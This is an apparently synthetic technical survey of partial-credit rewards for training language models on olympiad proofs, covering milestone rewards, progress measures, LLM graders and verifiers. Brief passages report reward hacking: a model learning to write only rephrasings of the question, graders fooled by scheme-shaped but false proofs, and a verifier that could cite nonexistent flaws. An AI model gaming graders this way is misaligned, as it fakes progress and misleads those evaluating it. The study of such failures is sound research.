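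The proposition depends on the assumption that a perfect strategy exists. For a single problem with a known solution, one exists in principle, because the model could write out the reference solution every time. But a full solution may not fit within the token limit, and Fu and colleagues accept that the best strategy is then to collect as much partial progress as possible. They say the limit is generally long enough for the proposition to apply in their synthetic tasks, but not in their mathematics experiments. A model also has to use one set of parameters for thousands of problems, and there may be no setting that solves all of them every time.

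Even when a perfect strategy exists, the proposition does not cover how the reward ranks imperfect strategies. Suppose the problem is worth four points. A safe strategy always earns three points but never solves the problem. A risky strategy solves it 30% of the time and otherwise earns nothing.

| Strategy | Average PPM reward | Average outcome reward |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 4 | 1 |
| Risky | 1.2 | 0.3 |
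| Safe | 3 | 0 |

The perfect strategy ranks first under both rewards, as the proposition guarantees, but the other two rank differently. The risky strategy would have to solve the problem more than 75% of the time to overtake the safe one.

A bonus for full solutions can change which strategy scores higher on average. In this example, a bonus of more than 6 points is enough, because 0.3 × (4 + 6) = 3. But if the risky strategy succeeded only 1% of the time, the bonus would have to exceed 296 points.

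No finite bonus works for every success rate. Suppose that two failed attempts earn different scores, a and b, where b is higher, and that a full solution earns S, which is higher still. A strategy that always produces the better failure averages b. Another strategy solves the problem with probability ε and otherwise produces the worse failure, so it averages εS + (1 − ε)a. This is less than b whenever

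ε < (b − a) / (S − a)

The outcome reward ranks these strategies in the opposite order, because only one of them ever solves the problem. So any whole-attempt reward that scores two failures differently can rank some pair of strategies wrongly. The only way to rule this out is to give every failure the same score, but then a group of attempts that all fail provides no training signal.

Designers can limit the conflict but not remove it. If the score differences between failed attempts are small compared with the score for a full solution, the reward ranks strategies wrongly only at low success rates. Small differences also produce small updates when every attempt in a group fails, unless the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, which scales the updates back up. Fu and colleagues leave out this division. The wrong ranking may also do little harm if the safe strategy is a step towards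 the full solution, because a model that reliably earns three points is better placed to earn the fourth.

The proposition is also limited because it compares the total rewards of whole attempts, while in the version that Fu and colleagues analyse mathematically, the update weights each step only by that step's reward. Suppose the remainder proof and the unfinished attempt each have two segments. The remainder proof earns nothing for checking three cases in its first segment, then all 4 points for finishing in its second. The unfinished attempt earns 2 points and then 1. If the update compares segments in the same position, the first segment of the valid proof has an advantage of −1, although the second segment could not have succeeded without it.

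In most of their experiments, Fu and colleagues also add the outcome reward to every segment of an attempt. With the count scaled to run from 0 to 1, the first segment of the valid proof then earns 1, while the first segment of the other attempt earns 0.5. This correction works only when some attempt in the group succeeds. On their hardest problems, where almost no attempts succeeded, they trained on the PPM reward alone.

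### How much clearer the signal becomes

The main argument for accepting these risks is Theorem 5.1, which compares how noisy the updates are. The theorem applies to a task with n points, where the model tries one point per turn. Once an attempt has all the prerequisites of a point, it reaches that point with probability p. The *signal-to-noise ratio* is the average size of the update in a given direction divided by its standard deviation from one attempt to the next. Averaging over k independent attempts multiplies the ratio by √k, so if the ratio falls by half, training needs four times as many attempts to get an equally clear update.

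The outcome reward's rate is p^(n/2) because an attempt contributes to the update only if it reaches all n points. The average update therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to pⁿ, but its standard deviation shrinks only in proportion to the square root of pⁿ.

The table compares this rate with the rates for milestone rewards. The last column assumes p = 0.5 and shows how the number of attempts needed for an equally clear update changes when a task grows from 10 points to 20.

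| Reward | Ratio is proportional to | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | p^(n/2) | 1,024 times as many |
| Milestones, one score per attempt | 1/√n | twice as many |
| Milestones, credit per step, each step needs the one before | a constant | about the same |
| Milestones, credit per step, no step needs another | √n | half as many |

The contrast depends heavily on p. If the model reaches each point 90% of the time, the longer task needs only about 2.9 times as many attempts under the outcome reward, so milestones help much less.

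How well milestone rewards work also depends on the graph. They do worst on what Fu and colleagues call a dandelion, which is a chain of points followed by many others that all become available at once. A proof with one key lemma and many consequences has this shape. In the worst cases, the ratio falls to about √(log n)/n with one score per attempt and 1/√n with credit for each step. Both declines are still far slower than exponential.

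The formulas omit GRPO's subtraction of the group's mean, which probably makes the single score look worse than it is in practice. If no step depends on another, subtracting the mean removes enough noise to keep the ratio roughly constant as n grows, instead of letting it fall as 1/√n. Credit for each step still has the advantage, but a smaller one.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem assumes the steps are independent. Once a step's prerequisites are in place, success at that step must be unrelated to success at the others. The text of one step must also carry no information about whether the others succeed. In a geometry proof, however, choosing to use coordinates in the first line affects every later step. The theorem also gives every step the same p. If nine steps are easy and the model finds the key idea once in 10,000 attempts, milestones give a clear signal about the easy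 steps and almost none about the key idea.

Even when the assumptions hold, the signal is spread unevenly. When each step depends on the one before, the average signal from step v is proportional to p^(v−1). With ten steps and p = 0.5, the first three steps provide about 88% of the signal and the last provides 0.1%. An attempt earns credit for the last step only by completing all ten, as the outcome reward also requires. Milestones can help the model with that step only indirectly, by making the earlier ones more reliable.

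## What makes a milestone valid?

A milestone is worth rewarding only if reaching it brings an attempt closer to a full solution. It can be defined as a step of a known proof, a weaker form of the target result, or any step that makes success more likely. These definitions often give different milestones, even on a short problem.

Suppose that in a group of n people, no three all know one another. Contestants must prove that at most n²/4 pairs of people know each other. Let e be the number of such pairs, and let d(x) be the number of people that person x knows. The reference solution has three steps:

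1. If x and y know each other, nobody else knows both of them. Therefore d(x) + d(y) ≤ n.
2. Add up this inequality over all e pairs. Each person x belongs to d(x) pairs, so the sum of all the squares d(x)² is at most en.
3. The numbers d(x) add up to 2e, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the sum of their squares is at least 4e²/n. Hence 4e²/n ≤ en, which gives e ≤ n²/4.

### Steps of the reference solution

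The simplest approach is to make each of these steps a milestone. Fu and colleagues do this for PPM by asking a language model for 6 to 12 statements that a judge can check with a yes or no. They tested the extraction on synthetic word problems, where the correct list of milestones is known. Four models recovered between 94% and 99.7% of the milestones on average, depending on the model and the length of the problem. It is unclear how well the models draw the prerequisite graphs, because the table for the graphs contains the same twelve numbers as the table for the milestones, which looks like a copying error.

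The milestones can only be as good as the reference solution. Fu and colleagues tell the model not to add rigour that the solution lacks. The sample solution in their instructions, for example, finds the numbers α for which an inequality holds for every positive integer n, but it relies on approximations that are accurate only for large n. The sample milestones follow the same argument, so an attempt can reach all of them without proving the claim for small n. This matters less in their experiments, where a program also checks the final answer, than it would for proofs.

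A list taken from one solution is also unfair to attempts that take other routes. The problem about acquaintances has another proof, which starts from the largest set A of mutual strangers. Let a be the size of A. The people that x knows are all strangers to one another, so d(x) ≤ a for every x. Every pair who know each other includes someone outside A, so there are at most (n − a)a such pairs, which is never more than n²/4. An attempt that proves d(x) ≤ a and then runs out of space is well on the way to a full solution but has completed none of the three reference steps. PPM's prerequisite rule can help an attempt that finishes by this route, but not one that stops halfway.

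Requiring the model to follow the reference solution's order as well makes the problem much worse. Fu and colleagues tested a version of PPM that rewarded points only when the model reached them in that order. With a training limit of 4,096 tokens, the model then succeeded in 0.04% of attempts at the very hard final-answer problems, compared with 3.5% for ordinary PPM and 0.4% for the untrained model. They suggest that the model may almost never reach some points. If one of these comes early, the model gets no reward for any later points.

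Designers can add more routes to the marking scheme, as Qu and colleagues did for the geometry problem with two chains of checkpoints, but this covers only the routes they think of. Ma and colleagues tested an instruction that lets the grader match a valid alternative approach to checkpoints of equal value, and a stricter one that penalises any departure from the scheme. The flexible instruction works well for a finished proof, since the grader only has to check that it is correct, but for an unfinished proof the grader also has to judge how much work remains, which is hard without knowing how the route ends.

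Ma and colleagues had experts rate the generated marking schemes, and the experts' feedback determined which model wrote the final ones. About 15% of those final schemes, roughly 22 of 145, still fell short of the experts' standard. The experts could work around a poor scheme when they scored proofs, because they were told to treat it as a description of the expected route and to give credit for valid alternatives. An automatic grader that follows a poor scheme closely will repeat the scheme's mistakes on every attempt at the problem. If the same share of schemes in QED-Nano's training set were weak, about 750 of its 5,000 problems would be affected, though the share may well be lower because a newer model wrote those schemes.

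### Results ranked by strength

Another approach is to reward what an attempt proves, whatever method it uses. In the acquaintance problem, this means ranking upper bounds on e. The bound n(n − 1)/2 would get no points because it is just the total number of pairs. In any group of three people, at most two of the three pairs know each other. Averaging over all such groups shows that at most two thirds of all pairs do, which gives the better bound e ≤ n(n − 1)/3. A marking scheme could give this bound two points and the full result seven.

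One of QED-Nano's schemes has a similar structure. For a problem about a sequence, it gives one point for an inequality, four for showing that the sequence is bounded and two for showing that it is periodic. Every periodic sequence is bounded, so boundedness is a weaker form of the final result. In principle, a model could prove boundedness by any method.

This approach is fairer to different routes, but someone has to decide in advance which weaker results count and how many points each is worth. Some pairs of results also cannot be ranked by strength, because neither implies the other. In the acquaintance problem, for example, one attempt might prove the full bound only for groups in which everyone knows the same number of people, while another proves the weaker bound for all groups.

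A stronger result is not always closer to a full solution either. The argument about groups of three uses only the limit of two pairs per group, so it can't give a better bound than n(n − 1)/3. To reach n²/4, an attempt has to start again with a different idea. An attempt that completes the first two steps of the reference solution has not yet stated any upper bound on e, but it is one standard inequality away from a full solution. Ranking attempts by the strength of their results would therefore favour the argument about groups of three, even though it can't be extended to reach n²/4.

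### Steps that make success more likely

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, measure directly whether a step helps. They use a model called the *prover* to complete an attempt from a given point. The progress made by a step is the change in the prover's chance of success:

progress = Q(after the step) − Q(before the step)

Q is the probability that the prover reaches the correct final answer from that point. For example, if 4 of 16 completions succeed when started just before a step and 8 of 16 succeed when started just after it, the estimated progress is +0.25. Because generating so many completions takes a lot of compute, Setlur and colleagues train another model to predict progress from the text.

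This definition doesn't require a list of approved proof approaches. A prover that knows the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality would probably succeed more often after reading either that d(x) + d(y) ≤ n or that d(x) ≤ a. The weaker bound n(n − 1)/3 would probably make little difference.

Setlur and colleagues reward a step for the change in Q, the chance of success, because the level of Q mostly depends on what came before the step. In one of their illustrations, a step that lowers Q by 0.05 still ends with a higher Q than a step that raises it by 0.20 from a lower starting point.

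When an attempt ends, Q is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The progress of all the steps in an attempt therefore adds up to the outcome minus the prover's chance of success at the start. All failed attempts at a problem have the same total, as they do under potential-based shaping when the final potential is zero. Training still treats them differently because the update credits each step for its own progress, in addition to the usual outcome reward.

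If the prover is the model being trained, the added term gives the same update as the outcome reward alone, because that update already reinforces each step according to its effect on the model's chance of success. Setlur and colleagues therefore use a different prover, such as a best-of-K version of the model, which writes K completions and submits the best one. If this prover always recognises a correct completion, its chance of success is the model's pass@K, 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ, where q is the chance that a single completion is correct. The table applies this formula to a step that raises q from 5% to 15%.

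| K | Success before the step | Success after the step | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 15.0% | 10.0 points |
| 4 | 18.5% | 47.8% | 29.3 points |
| 32 | 80.6% | 99.4% | 18.8 points |
| 128 | 99.9% | 100.0% | 0.1 points |

A moderately stronger prover makes the step's effect easier to see, but a very strong one succeeds with or without the step. In search experiments with a 2-billion-parameter model, where progress helped decide which partial solutions to continue, K = 4 worked better than K = 2 or K = 32. A 27-billion-parameter model also did better with a 9-billion-parameter prover than with itself as the prover.

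Setlur and colleagues prove, for a simplified form of training, that the guaranteed improvement depends on two properties of the prover. It grows when progress, as measured with the prover, varies more between the steps the model might take, and shrinks when the steps that help the prover differ greatly from those that help the model. For instance, a strong prover might benefit from an advanced lemma that the model being trained cannot use.

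The measure can't detect progress when no completion ever succeeds. In that case q is zero before and after every step, so even proving a key lemma counts as no progress. A larger K doesn't help if q is exactly zero, because 1 − (1 − 0)ᴷ is also zero. If q is tiny but not zero, it is hard to measure because all the completions from a given point will usually fail, which is the same problem as an all-fail group, but at each point within an attempt.

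A stronger model can supply the missing successes on problems that are hard only for the model in training. On problems that no available model solves, every step would still have an estimated progress of zero. Showing the prover the reference solution would not help, because the prover could then finish the proof from almost any point, and every step would look equally useless.

For proofs, Q should be the chance of a complete and correct argument, so a grader has to read every completion. A 20-step attempt has 21 points before, between and after its steps, so sampling 16 completions at each point means writing and grading 336 proofs.

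### Special cases, conjectures and half-solutions

The definitions differ most on work that is correct but incomplete. A marking scheme can settle such cases in advance. Without one, the grader has to decide. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) leaves the decision to the grader in an olympiad system built at NVIDIA, which scored 30 of 42 points at the 2026 IMO. The system's judge works without a reference solution. Its instructions are to identify the milestones that a complete solution requires and give a score from 0 to 7 for what the proof establishes.

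A *special case* deserves credit if its proof contains an idea that the general proof needs. Checking the acquaintance problem for five people contributes almost nothing. But suppose everyone knows the same number of people, d. The first reference step then gives 2d ≤ n, so e = nd/2 ≤ n²/4. This proof contains the main idea, and all that remains is to extend it to people with unequal numbers of acquaintances. Similarly, the scheme for the polynomial problem gives one point for a complete proof when k = 1 and none for specific examples.

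An unproved conjecture is harder to judge. The polynomial scheme gives nothing for merely stating theorems, or for claiming without justification that one case is enough. Since the NVIDIA judge scores what a proof establishes, it should also give nothing for an unproved lemma. But the QED-Nano scheme for the sequence problem awards its first point to attempts that "state or prove" the inequality. PPM is more lenient still, instructing its judge to check whether a result matches the milestone and to ignore whether the reasoning behind it was sound or the earlier steps were correct.

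This leniency is reasonable for calculations, because a model is unlikely to guess several intermediate values correctly. Lemmas are often easier to guess, but finding the right conjecture can be a large part of solving a problem, and a prover that is given it may succeed much more often. The progress measure would reward the conjecture, while a strict marking scheme would not. One compromise is to give most of the credit for the proof and a little for the conjecture. Moshkov and colleagues make this distinction easier to apply by asking their proof-writing models, in several of the prompts, to present their strongest rigorous partial result and name the exact gap if they can't finish.

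*Routine set-up* should earn nothing, but it can easily end up in generated lists. Fu and colleagues' instructions tell the model to leave out background facts unless they are essential, yet the first sample milestone is to state that the inequality must hold for all positive integers, which only repeats the question. The third is the formula for 1 + 2 + … + n. Points for set-up do no direct harm if every attempt earns them, because subtracting the group's mean removes them, but if only some attempts earn them, the update rewards writing the set-up.

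The progress measure normally gives no credit for repeating the question, since repeating it doesn't change Q, the prover's chance of solving the problem. This holds only if the reward is the change in Q. When Setlur and colleagues instead rewarded the level of Q under a strong prover, the model learned to write nothing but rephrasings of the question.

A *true lemma on a route that cannot work*, such as the bound from groups of three, earns no credit when scored against the reference steps, but earns some when lemmas are ranked by strength. It should also show little progress when measured with a suitable prover, although that prover may be unable to distinguish a dead end from a difficult route.

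The difficulty is different for the NVIDIA judge, because few lemmas are strictly required for a complete solution. The inequality d(x) + d(y) ≤ n is central to the reference solution, but the proof that uses the set A does not use it. The judge probably has to choose a route to a proof, work out how it would end, and estimate how much of it the attempt has covered. For a hard problem, this may be almost as difficult as solving it.

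The value of *one half of a "find all" problem* depends on which half is hard. In the 2024 IMO problem about greatest common divisors, the hard half is ruling out every pair except a = b = 1. In other problems, finding an example is hard and ruling out anything better is easy, so a fixed rule such as half the points for each direction would be wrong for both kinds of problem. The progress measure is also misleading here if success means only a correct final answer, because writing "a = b = 1" would raise the prover's chance of success to nearly 1 even though the attempt has proved almost nothing.

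Moshkov and colleagues used their milestone judge to choose which proofs to submit and to score experiments, but not as a training reward. For reinforcement learning, they largely followed the reward design of DeepSeekMath-V2 and kept only problems that the model had solved in one, two or three of four attempts. Their results therefore do not show how well milestones identified this way would work in training.

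### Checking milestones against success rates

Fu and colleagues check milestones taken from a reference solution against the model's chance of success. They reason that as the model is given more of the solution, both the number of milestones it reaches and its chance of success should rise.

Fu and colleagues tested this on eight very hard problems with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. For each problem, they put 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the reference solution in the prompt. The model wrote eight continuations of up to 4,096 tokens at each percentage, 320 in all. A judge counted the milestones in each continuation, and the researchers compared the average count with the share of correct final answers.

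They measure agreement with Kendall's rank correlation. For every pair of conditions, they check whether the one with the higher count also has the higher success rate. The correlation is the number of pairs that agree minus the number that disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. It was 0.856 for PPM's judge prompt and 0.768 for a standard rubric prompt. If there were no ties, about 93% of pairs agreed under the PPM prompt and 88% under the standard one. The judge gives only a list of yes or no answers under the standard prompt, but must also quote evidence from the attempt for each milestone under the PPM prompt.

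This is some evidence that the PPM prompt gives more consistent milestone counts, but the test is small and the difference could partly be chance. Fu and colleagues also chose the prompt to maximise this agreement, so if they chose it on the same problems, 0.856 probably overstates the agreement on new ones.

Even a perfect correlation would leave much about the milestones untested. A longer excerpt from the solution raises the success rate and also gives the model more text to repeat. If someone cut the reference solution into ten arbitrary pieces and counted how many each continuation restates, that count would probably correlate well with success too, although the pieces have no mathematical meaning. The test can also miss a worthless milestone among nine useful ones, because it uses only the total.

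The test also doesn't show whether the milestones are fair to solutions that take other routes, since every excerpt comes from the reference solution. The excerpts are therefore as correct as that solution, whereas in training the judge mostly reads the model's own failed attempts. A judge that gives credit for unsupported claims could do well on the test and still reward bad arguments in training. Success here means a correct final answer, so the test cannot show whether reaching more milestones leads to valid proofs more often.

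The correlation also doesn't show how much credit each milestone should get. Fu and colleagues expect the success rate to rise linearly with the count, but a rank correlation measures only whether the order matches. Their theoretical model, in which the remaining steps each succeed independently with probability p, predicts a curve. With four steps and p = 0.5, the chance of finishing is 6.25% at the start, then 12.5%, 25%, 50% and 100% as the steps are completed. The first step raises the chance by 6.25 percentage points and the last by 50, yet PPM gives them equal credit.

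Fu and colleagues suggest adding a small set of attempts in which a person has found where the reasoning goes wrong. A good judge's milestone count should reflect that error, so the set could expose a judge that rewards unsound arguments. The set could also include unfinished attempts that take other routes, if someone who understands those routes decides how far each attempt got.

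## Can an automatic grader score an unfinished proof?

A grader can reject a proof after finding one fatal error, but before accepting it, the grader has to check that every step is justified and that the last one gives the required conclusion. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Proof-RM* that this checking is still easier than writing the proof, because the grader can follow the argument line by line without finding new ideas. They trained their grader to answer only "true" or "false".

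Much of this advantage disappears with unfinished proofs, because the grader also has to decide what the attempt has established and how much work remains. *RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia et al., 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro as a grader on two sets of model-written proofs. The first contains solutions to 90 problems from the IMO Shortlist, the list of candidate problems for the contest. The second comes from *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on recent contests. Its team uses human graders for proofs because they consider automatic grading inadequate.

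When Gemini saw only the problem and the attempt, it separated correct solutions from incorrect ones well. But it almost never gave a score below 3, so its scores did not reliably separate attempts with some progress from those with none. On average, its scores were off by 2.32 points on the MathArena proofs and 1.76 on the Shortlist proofs. Giving every proof the average score would have reduced these errors to 1.87 and 1.68.

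Mahdavi and colleagues then tested a workflow that groups known solutions by approach, finds the group closest to the attempt, and divides 7 points among the steps of that group's solution. The version that awards points for milestones had average errors of 1.26 and 1.20. Giving the grader a similar solution without a marking scheme helped much less, with errors of 2.27 and 1.58. Averaging repeated runs of the original grader brought no consistent improvement, so the extra computation does not explain the gain.

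### How closely graders match experts

Ma and colleagues studied in more detail what a grader needs. Their experts scored 435 solutions to the 145 problems in ProofBench, one per problem from each of o3, Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-R1. For 41% of the solutions, more than one expert gave a score, and these scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. Even a very good grader would therefore sometimes disagree with a given expert.

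Two measures describe a grader's mistakes. The *mean absolute error* is the average distance between its scores and the experts' scores. The *bias* is the average of the grader's score minus the experts' score, so it is positive when the grader scores too high on average. If experts give three proofs 0, 3 and 7 points and the grader gives them 2, 3 and 5, the mean absolute error is 1.33 but the bias is zero.

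The table shows the mean absolute error for four graders, with the bias in brackets.

| The grader sees the problem, the attempt and | o3 | GPT-5 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing else | 1.68 (+0.92) | 1.71 (+1.03) | 2.11 (+1.50) | 2.84 (+2.58) |
| a reference solution | 1.33 (+0.48) | 1.40 (+0.80) | 1.91 (+1.29) | 2.74 (+2.45) |
| a marking scheme | 1.07 (−0.38) | 1.02 (−0.18) | 1.14 (+0.15) | 1.30 (+0.42) |
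| both | 0.96 (−0.01) | 1.06 (+0.30) | 1.34 (+0.63) | 1.36 (+0.73) |

The marking scheme makes the biggest difference to a grader's accuracy. Ma and colleagues tested six models and found that adding a reference solution to the scheme helped only o3. It increased the error of the other five, slightly for some and substantially for others.

Without either, the graders were too generous, mostly towards weak proofs. On proofs worth 0 to 2 points, o3 gave 1.7 points too many on average. On proofs worth 5 to 7, it gave 0.8 points fewer than with the extra information. This shrinks the gap between weak and strong proofs by about 2.5 points, and subtracting the group's mean does not restore it.

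The best grader, ProofGrader, takes the median of five o3 runs that use both the reference solution and the marking scheme. Its mean absolute error is 0.926, compared with 0.981 for a typical single run. It also came close to the experts at choosing the best of 16 proofs, but that test depends only on which proof the grader ranks first, while the group-relative update uses all 16 scores.

The grader's error may also be higher than 0.926 on new problems. Ma and colleagues chose the grader's design using the same dataset on which they measured this error, and the grader used the same marking schemes as the experts. Its accuracy fell when they replaced those schemes with newly generated ones, so part of its agreement with the experts comes from using the same schemes.

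The remaining mistakes go in both directions. ProofGrader sometimes gave too much credit to attempts that followed the marking scheme's structure or used sophisticated methods, although their central claims were false. A model in training could learn to exploit this. In other cases it deducted points twice for the same flaw or required too much detail. A grader's bias can also depend on which model wrote the proof. With both kinds of help, Gemini overscored its own proofs by 1.42 points on average but had almost no bias on o3's.

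### Results from newer models

The graders in that study date from 2024 and 2025. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested newer graders on 48 solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They started from correct solutions and added errors that should lower the score by a certain number of points, such as an unjustified use of a lemma.

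They measured agreement with *quadratic weighted kappa*, which is 1 for identical scores and about 0 for chance agreement, and penalises large differences more than small ones. Two experts' scores had a kappa of 0.76. No model reached 0.70 when given the reference solution and marking scheme, and none exceeded 0.53 without them.

Newer models erred in different directions. With both kinds of help, a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro gave on average 1.35 points too many and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 gave 2.24 too many, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.69 too few. With ProofGrader's instructions, Gemini's agreement with the experts rose only from 0.45 to 0.46.

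These results do not show that newer models grade worse than o3 did, because nearly correct proofs with hidden errors test a grader differently from the ordinary failed attempts in ProofBench, and 48 solutions to six problems are a small sample. The test also mostly measures whether a grader notices an error and judges how serious it is. Grading an attempt that stops halfway requires judging what remains to be proved, which planted errors test less directly.

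Ospanov and colleagues improved some graders by having the model argue for each of the eight possible scores and then rate how fair those scores were, rating the most promising scores more times. Gemini's agreement rose to 0.63 and its bias fell to +0.34. But each attempt requires eight arguments and 16 ratings, so a group of 16 attempts takes 384 calls to the grader. That may be practical for a benchmark, but it is a lot of computation for training.

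Graders can also be too harsh on partial work. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) tested six configurations of recent models on an undergraduate discrete mathematics exam. With the original instructions, the models sometimes missed valid partial reasoning, and more generous instructions reduced the average error for every model family. Subtracting a fixed amount from every score is therefore not a reliable correction, because automatic graders are not always too generous.

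### What training needs from a grader

Even a grader with a low average error can distort the advantages. Suppose the four attempts at the polynomial problem deserve 0, 1, 3 and 5 points, but the grader gives A two points for quoting a relevant theorem and gives C one point too few.

| Attempt | Correct score | Correct advantage | Grader's score | Resulting advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −2.25 | 2 | −0.5 |
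| B | 1 | −1.25 | 1 | −1.5 |
| C | 3 | +0.75 | 2 | −0.5 |
| D | 5 | +2.75 | 5 | +2.5 |

The mean absolute error is 0.75, lower than ProofGrader's average. But the update now discourages C, which completed two of the four steps. It also discourages B, which proved a valid special case, more strongly than A, which proved nothing.

Qu and colleagues chose QED-Nano's grader by the average error in its advantages. They first compared five sets of instructions on 438 MathArena solutions that humans had scored. GPT-OSS-20B had the smallest error, 1.21 points, with a strict version of the ProofBench instructions. With the other four sets, its error ranged from 1.36 to 1.57 points.

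The strict version may be less fair to unusual approaches. The grader must match a valid alternative method to equivalent checkpoints, but must also deduct points automatically when an attempt omits a step in the marking scheme. These instructions conflict whenever an alternative method makes a listed step unnecessary.

Qu and colleagues then compared graders on attempts at 60 of their own training problems, treating Gemini 3 Pro's scores as correct.

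| Grader | Marking scheme only | With reference solution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 1.19 | 1.26 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 1.17 | 1.19 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium reasoning | 1.16 | 1.24 |

The larger model was hardly better, so they used the smaller, faster one. Adding a reference solution made the scores slightly worse, as it did for most of the models in the ProofBench study.

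The second comparison shows how well the small graders imitate Gemini, including any mistakes it makes. Qu and colleagues say that Gemini's scores agreed with human judgement, and a human evaluator who later checked a sample of proofs found its grading only occasionally a little too generous. Ospanov and colleagues' results are less reassuring, although they used a preview version and planted errors. The error of 1.21 on human-scored proofs suggests that GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy does not depend entirely on using Gemini as the standard.

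An average error of about 1.2 points is still large when many milestones are worth only one or two. Training can tolerate some random error, which tends to cancel out over thousands of attempts and mainly slows learning down. But if the grader consistently favours one kind of writing, the errors don't cancel, and the model learns to write that way.

### The 2026 IMO

Official marks for NVIDIA's system at the 2026 IMO provide a test with stronger graders. The system scored 30 points, with full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6. Moshkov and colleagues compared this result with two automatic estimates, one from the models that checked proofs during the contest and one made afterwards by a jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8.

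Both estimates were about 32 points, and all of the excess over the official score came from Problems 3 and 6. The models therefore gave the two failed proofs about four points in total, twice as many as the official graders. A single lenient judge is unlikely to explain this, because the jury used the lowest of its three scores. If the first scores differed by more than two points, the jury graded the proof again before taking the lowest. Moshkov and colleagues conclude that the models probably miss the same errors.

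The error is only two points out of 42, but all of it falls on unfinished or incorrect proofs, the ones for which partial credit matters. Two problems are too few to estimate how often this happens. Neither estimate used a reference solution or a marking scheme, and in the ProofBench study graders without this help were also too generous to weak proofs. The result is a reason for caution about grading without a scheme, but it doesn't show how well the same models would grade with one.

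Human partial scores also depend on the marking scheme. The system kept working after the contest and found a better attempt at Problem 6, which independent mathematicians scored 4 out of 7. They did not have the official scheme, so the official graders might have scored it differently.

### A coarser scale

Another option is to ask the grader for less detail. The verifier in *DeepSeekMath-V2* uses only three scores:

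- **1** for a complete and rigorous proof.
- **0.5** for a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or missing details.
- **0** for a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap.

The grader needs no reference solution or marking scheme, so this scale also works for problems that nobody has solved. The grader also does not have to estimate how far an unfinished proof has progressed. Having fewer levels may also help its scores agree with human scores. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that models and people agreed most on a scale from 0 to 5 and least on one from 0 to 10. However, the study used general tasks and did not test proofs or a three-level scale.

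However, most partial progress earns nothing. The middle score is for a nearly finished proof, so an attempt that proves a key lemma and then stops gets 0, the same as an empty page. Of the four attempts at the polynomial problem, A, B and C would all get 0, and D would get 0.5 only if the grader considered its mistake in the lemma minor. If D also got 0, the group would again provide no signal about progress.

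DeepSeek trained its verifier on proofs that experts had scored on this scale. If the expert's score is s and the verifier's is s′, the verifier's reward is 1 − |s′ − s|. But this reward depends only on the score, so a verifier could earn full reward for scoring a flawed proof correctly while reporting flaws that do not exist.

DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, to check whether the reported flaws are real and justify the score. The verifier's reward became

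R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta

Here R_format is 1 if the response has the required format and 0 otherwise, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating of the analysis. With this change, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same. But the meta-verifier supplied both the reward and the quality ratings, so part of the improvement could come from the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly, even if they are no better.

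Separate evidence suggests that models often give the right score for the wrong reasons. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tested models as proof checkers, first on their verdicts alone and then on whether they had also found the error that experts had marked. Under the stricter test, accuracy on invalid proofs fell by an average of 12.3 percentage points, and the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored only 55.8%.

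The meta-verifier also helped DeepSeek label new proofs automatically. The verifier examines each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a flaw. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms none of the reported flaws, the proof gets a score of 1. In the remaining cases, DeepSeek discards the proof or sends it to an expert. This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training.

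When DeepSeek trained the model that writes proofs, it also rewarded the model for judging its own work honestly. For a correctly formatted response, the reward is

R = 0.76s + 0.24(1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta

Now s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the model gives itself, and R_meta rates its self-assessment. A model that writes a failed proof and correctly explains why it deserves 0 earns 0.24. If it instead claims a perfect score for that proof, it earns nothing. Attempts can therefore have different advantages even when every proof scores 0, but these differences reward the model for recognising failure and give no credit for a useful lemma. Moshkov and colleagues removed the self-assessment term when they trained their system.

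They also used the same three levels to measure how much repeated checks can reduce mistakes. They took 300 proofs and counted a proof as correct if their jury of three models gave it 7 points. During the contest, their system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments from two models were 1. On the test set, this rule accepted 1.1% of the incorrect proofs but rejected 81.3% of the correct ones. Requiring only 14 of the 16 judgments to be 1 reduced wrong rejections to 59.4% but raised wrong acceptances to 17.0%.

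A strict rule suits a search for proofs, because the system can keep improving a correct proof that it has rejected. As a training reward, the same rule would give most valid proofs no reward. Repeated checks don't help when the models share a mistake. One proof that relied on a false claim of symmetry passed all 16 judgments and eight more from a third model, but the jury gave it 0.

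## Can a proof checker certify milestones?

Several language models can miss the same error in a proof, so agreement between graders does not guarantee that a lemma is correct. A *proof assistant* offers a stronger guarantee. Users write theorems and proofs in a formal language, and the proof assistant checks every step against fixed logical rules. Most research on training models with proof assistants uses Lean.

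A Lean proof is a series of commands called *tactics*. Each tactic proves the current goal or replaces it with other goals. When no goals remain, Lean's core program, the kernel, checks the finished proof. A lemma that passes this check is certainly proved, as long as the proof uses no extra assumptions. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), for example, accepts only proofs that rest on Lean's three standard axioms and rejects any that bypass the kernel.

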